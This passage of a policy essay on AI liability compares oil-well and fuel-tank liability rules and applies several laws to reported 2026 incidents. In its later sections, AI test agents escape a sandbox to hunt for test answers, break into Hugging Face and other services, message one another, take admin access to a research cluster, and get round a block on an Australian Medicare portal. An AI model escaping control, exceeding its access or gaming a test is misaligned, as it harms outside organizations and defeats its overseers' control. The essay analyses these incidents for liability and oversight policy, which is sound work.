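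The Texas results apply more directly to small companies that adapt powerful models and sell them cheaply. Such a company can charge less than a careful rival partly because it would never pay for a serious accident. A modest bond or compulsory insurance might keep the worst of these companies out of risky uses, such as running hospital systems, but also exclude some careful start-ups.

None of the studies can show how companies respond to a very rare disaster. Economists could detect a one-fifth fall in leaks in Michigan because there were thousands to count. Suppose five frontier developers each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. On average, there would be about one catastrophe every 200 years. A new liability rule that cut the risk by a fifth would reduce that to one every 250 years, and no researcher could ever detect the difference by counting catastrophes.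 Near misses are more frequent, but a developer could learn to prevent those without making a catastrophe less likely.

The small number of AI developers is a separate problem. Texas could lose more than a quarter of its smallest oil producers in a year and have others take over their wells. If a bond requirement drove out one of five frontier developers, the industry might lose its most careful firm. A government might well grant an exemption before that happened, and developers that expected one would not change their behavior.

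Insurers' lack of data may matter less than it seems. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, a study of how insurers treat unfamiliar risks, classed underground tanks with earthquakes as risks where both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain. Insurance for tanks later became cheaper and more widely available, which R Street Institute attributes partly to states' milder liability rules. Tank insurers, though, saw enough leaks to learn what a leak cost, and they could reward an obvious precaution, replacing an old tank. Insurers could learn in the same way from AI agents that delete files or send money to the wrong account, but they have no equally simple sign that a model is unlikely to help somebody build a weapon.

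AI harm may also be harder to trace than a leak from a fuel tank, because a tank stays in one place. The Texas database gives each orphan well an operator number, so the state knows whom to pursue. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such record of who uses it. Such a developer resembles a firm that sells its wells to small operators, but it can keep using the model, and there may be thousands of new operators.

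Any rule modeled on Texas's would have to specify who gets paid first when a developer fails. Boomhower notes that a firm could escape all liability by borrowing against everything it owns, if its lenders ranked ahead of the people it harmed. Texas prevents this by giving the state's cleanup claims priority over secured lenders. American bankruptcy law usually gives accident victims no such priority, so an AI developer that pledged its data centers to its lenders could leave victims with little to collect.

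## The agent break-ins of 2026 under each rule

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. The damage was far below the thresholds in the catastrophe laws, but outsiders still had to investigate and repair it. Some of the rules would make a developer pay for that work, and others would not cover it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 10 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and went looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it never planned to release. Most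 of the agents already had the right answer, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced them to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also closed the security flaws that had let the agents in. A careful tally of the losses from the attack would leave out part of the cost of closing those flaws, because they were there beforehand and a criminal could have used them.

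The company first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used a freely available model on its own machines instead. One developer's precautions can therefore increase the victim's losses from another developer's accident.

Users seem to have lost little. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face statement that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the hacking test, and that the only customer records they read concerned searches of the site's data. OpenAI says agents also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. If 100,000 users each spent ten minutes on this and valued their time at $60 an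 hour, they lost $1 million in total but only $10 each, which is too little for anyone to sue over.

The agents also got into accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

OpenAI had losses of its own. The agents' activity knocked out an internal software service on 4 July, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Afterwards OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company called the cost "significant" but didn't give an amount.

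### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine reached a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The site blocked its access to some information, and the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

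The cost fell mostly on taxpayers. The government set up a task force, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer system, and started a forensic investigation with help from its cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The old portal was already due for replacement, so the break-in caused only part of the cost of moving the data.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. If the incident counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, this 30-day delay would far exceed the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline, though the bill might not require notice to a foreign victim. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the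 breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes government delays in Canberra.

| Who bore the loss | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The organization attacked | Investigation, rebuilt machines, new credentials | Investigation and moving data, at taxpayers' expense |
| Its users | Five datasets opened, tokens to replace | No known loss of personal data |
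| Other outsiders | Accounts on four services, an application at Modal | None confirmed |
| Public funds | Law enforcement time | Task force, intelligence agency's help |
| OpenAI | Paused training, delayed research, staff moved to security | Part of the cost of reviewing its agents' activity |

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face gave a dollar figure for any of these losses in its account of the attack, and the reports on Medicare give no figure for the Australian government's losses.

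### Anthropic's three victims

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The victims presumably had to investigate and clean up, as Hugging Face did, but the report does not give their costs.

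If each of the 15 systems cost its owner $20,000 to check and repair, the losses would total $300,000, but no single owner could easily justify the legal fees of suing. An insurer that covered most of the owners might sue, and so might a state.

### Who has asked for money

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents did, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The $100 million is the only large figure linked to the attack, but it doesn't measure the damage. Delangue wanted the computing power for developers and researchers who would build security tools, so most of the benefit would have gone to people the attack didn't affect.

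The attack did not ruin Hugging Face. In September Nvidia announced it would buy the company for $12.9 billion, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Nobody can say whether the price would have been higher without the attack. If the sale closes in 2027 as planned, Nvidia would control any claim Hugging Face has against OpenAI and might prefer not to sue a company that uses its chips.

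A public interest law group called LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September, asking a court to stop the company's agents from hacking again. Lotz (2026) called the case a landmark in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. He calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up its profits from the risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, and Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues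 OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the announcement of the suit, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A rule based on this argument would count what potential victims spend on their own defenses, which most of the other rules leave out. A small example is the ten minutes a Hugging Face user spent replacing a token.

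California's financial claim against OpenAI may be weaker than it sounds. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $200,000. The state would need 20,000 violations to reach $50 million, although it might get there by counting every person whom OpenAI allegedly misled about its safety. Recovering profits is also difficult because the main model involved was never on sale. A court order to change how OpenAI runs its tests could matter much more than the money, because the company would have to follow it regardless of the size of the victims' losses.

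None of this would compensate Hugging Face. The eight other states that had already sued OpenAI did so over harm to ChatGPT's users, not over the break-ins. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentions a settlement or insurance payment in its own account, and the Associated Press reports no fine. An insurer could have paid part of Hugging Face's costs without either company announcing it.

### The Hugging Face attack, rule by rule

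The table applies seven rules to the losses known so far. Three of the rules come from bills or insurance forms that may never have applied to OpenAI, so their rows show how each rule would have treated the losses if it had applied.

| Rule | Result | Text or interpretation? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attack was not a catastrophe | Text, on the known losses. Whether OpenAI had to plan for a worse attack is interpretation |
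| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The losses were far below "severe harm" | Text. Whether the models' abilities required safeguards is interpretation |
| Negligence with the economic loss rule | OpenAI was probably careless, but might owe little | Interpretation |
| Strict liability to non-users (Rhode Island's 2025 bill) | Hugging Face might have a claim | Interpretation |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | No immunity for OpenAI | Text, on the known losses |
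| EU Product Liability Directive | No claim for Hugging Face | Text |
| General liability policy with exclusion CG 40 47 | The insurer pays nothing | Text |

The agents did two of the things on SB 53's list: they carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. But the harm fell short of the law's billion-dollar threshold, which is about 8 percent of the price Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face. The law also requires developers to plan for foreseeable risks, and an attack that spread this far makes a more destructive one easier to foresee. SB 53 may therefore be most useful in shaping the plans that developers write after the attack.

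OpenAI's framework is based on what a model could do, so an accident that causes little loss can still count if it reveals a dangerous ability. OpenAI said it would take the incident to two of its safety committees under the framework after finishing its review. But the 2025 version required safeguards during development only at the higher of its two danger levels. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release could therefore reach the lower level without triggering any safeguards, even though it could still escape from a test.

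### Careless, but liable for what?

A court would have considerable evidence that OpenAI fell short of the standard of care. In late May, a team inside the company noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. After the outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected service and OpenAI resumed the tests. The people leading that response did not know how significant the earlier signs were. OpenAI had already built software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It now estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as several warnings the company failed to act on.

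OpenAI could answer that it had tested the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran, and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. This is a fair defense of the sandbox, but it doesn't excuse the lack of monitors, which are meant to catch an agent when other safeguards fail.

In an invented example, monitoring the tests would have cost $1 million and lowered the chance of a break-in from 10 percent to 1 percent. If a break-in costs outsiders $30 million, the monitoring prevents $2.7 million of expected harm, so the Hand rule requires it. But if the economic loss rule lets outsiders recover only $5 million of that $30 million, a developer that skips the monitoring faces expected damages of $500,000, half the price of the monitoring.

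Liability can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI also had a lot to lose. If the break-in cost the company another $100 million in delayed research, monitoring would have cut its own expected costs by $9 million, making it well worth buying even with no liability. Most likely, OpenAI underestimated the risk. Had it believed that monitoring would cut the chance of a break-in from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, its own expected saving would have been only $90,000. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, too, making an overoptimistic developer pay afterwards does too little.

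It is uncertain whether Hugging Face could recover its costs in negligence. The attack resembles Ramakrishnan's example of the database intrusions, in which the owner generally could not recover the cost of its investigation. Hugging Face's lawyers would argue that the compromised machines the company had to rebuild were damaged property. That argument might succeed for the cost of rebuilding, but it is weaker for the investigators' fees.

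Schneier, a security expert, asks why the government has not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control and led to the conviction of its author, Robert Morris, under that law. The comparison is imperfect because Morris deliberately released a program that entered other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its agents. The act also lets some victims sue for what they spend on investigation and repair, a loss that tort law tends to leave out. But it generally applies to people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and courts have not settled whether an agent's apparent intentions can count as its developer's.

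### Claims outside negligence

Rhode Island's 2025 bill would have dealt with that problem through its presumption about a model's state of mind. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's models, and a person who did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But the bill's actual-harm requirement might again exclude the investigators' fees. The bill also applies only when the model's user neither intended the conduct nor could reasonably have anticipated it, and the user in this case was OpenAI itself.

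Read literally, that condition could defeat the claim. Stronger evidence from Hugging Face that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack would also strengthen OpenAI's argument that the strict liability rule doesn't apply. A judge would probably reject this reading, because the condition seems designed to move responsibility from the developer to a separate user who is at fault. Adding one sentence about developers that test their own models would settle the question.

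Under Illinois's SB 3444, Hugging Face would have kept every claim it had, because its losses were too small for OpenAI to gain immunity.

The EU directive excludes Hugging Face because it is a company. The owners of the five datasets would not be covered either, even if they were private individuals, because the agents copied the data but, as far as anyone has reported, did not destroy or corrupt it. The attack also came too early for the directive to apply.

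Neither company has said in its account of the attack what insurance it holds. If OpenAI's general liability policy has the CG 40 47 exclusion for generative AI, Hugging Face would collect nothing through it. A cyber policy bought by Hugging Face would be more useful, because an AI agent that steals credentials does what a hacker does. The insurer could then try to recover what it paid from OpenAI, but it would face the same difficulties over negligence as Hugging Face.

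### Why did the companies pause?

OpenAI gave up training time and moved staff before any court had ordered it to pay anything. Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). One reading is that developers respond to harm they cause outsiders even when nobody makes them pay. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" that "should never have occurred" supports this reading. If this reading is right, the narrow coverage of the liability rules matters less than the table suggests.

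Alternatively, the companies may have been protecting themselves. The agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own research network, and the company was preparing to release Astra, a more powerful model. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards in response to both the attack and Astra's abilities. Anthropic was two months from publishing its prospectus. Customers of both companies had reason to wonder whether it was safe to let the same agents into their own systems.

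OpenAI's timeline gives the second reading some support. The company began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems, and linked the agents to Hugging Face only on the 20th, so the decision to stop the tests can't have been a reaction to Hugging Face's losses. The timing of the broader pause in training fits both readings, because it came later, when OpenAI knew about both the harm to Hugging Face and the danger to itself, and the whole industry was watching.

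The timing of the official inquiries doesn't make OpenAI's motive any clearer. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into the breach in September, after OpenAI had announced the pause. But the Federal Trade Commission had been examining AI companies since before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). If OpenAI already knew of that inquiry in July, it had a legal reason to look careful. OpenAI's decision to withhold a new model in September doesn't settle the question either. The company acted on its own test results, before the model could harm any customer, but a bad release would have hurt the company as well as outsiders.

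The Medicare incident is a better test. OpenAI knew about the breach for 30 days while the Australian government apparently did not. A company mainly concerned about its victims would have told them quickly and contacted somebody senior. The delay is only weak evidence against the first reading, because the harm was minor and OpenAI was also reviewing many other incidents.

To separate the two readings, researchers would need to compare incidents that hurt outsiders but stayed out of the news with embarrassing ones that hurt nobody. They could start with the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit. OpenAI's records might show how much outsiders lost in each incident, how much the company stood to lose, whether the public knew, and how long the company stopped work. The evidence would favor the first reading if OpenAI stopped for longer when outsiders lost more, even in incidents that stayed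 secret. It would favor the second if OpenAI stopped only when its own systems or reputation were at risk. The state may be able to obtain these records and the messages in which managers discussed the pause.

Precautions that benefit only outsiders would also be useful evidence of OpenAI's motives. Monitoring its agents protects the company's own network as well as other people's, so paying for it reveals little about those motives. Telling victims about a breach on the day OpenAI discovers it, or paying for their repairs without a lawsuit, would reveal more. So would its behavior after attention fades. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. If it still paid for all of that monitoring after the lawsuits had ended and a competitor had stopped doing the same, fear of inquiries would be a poor explanation.
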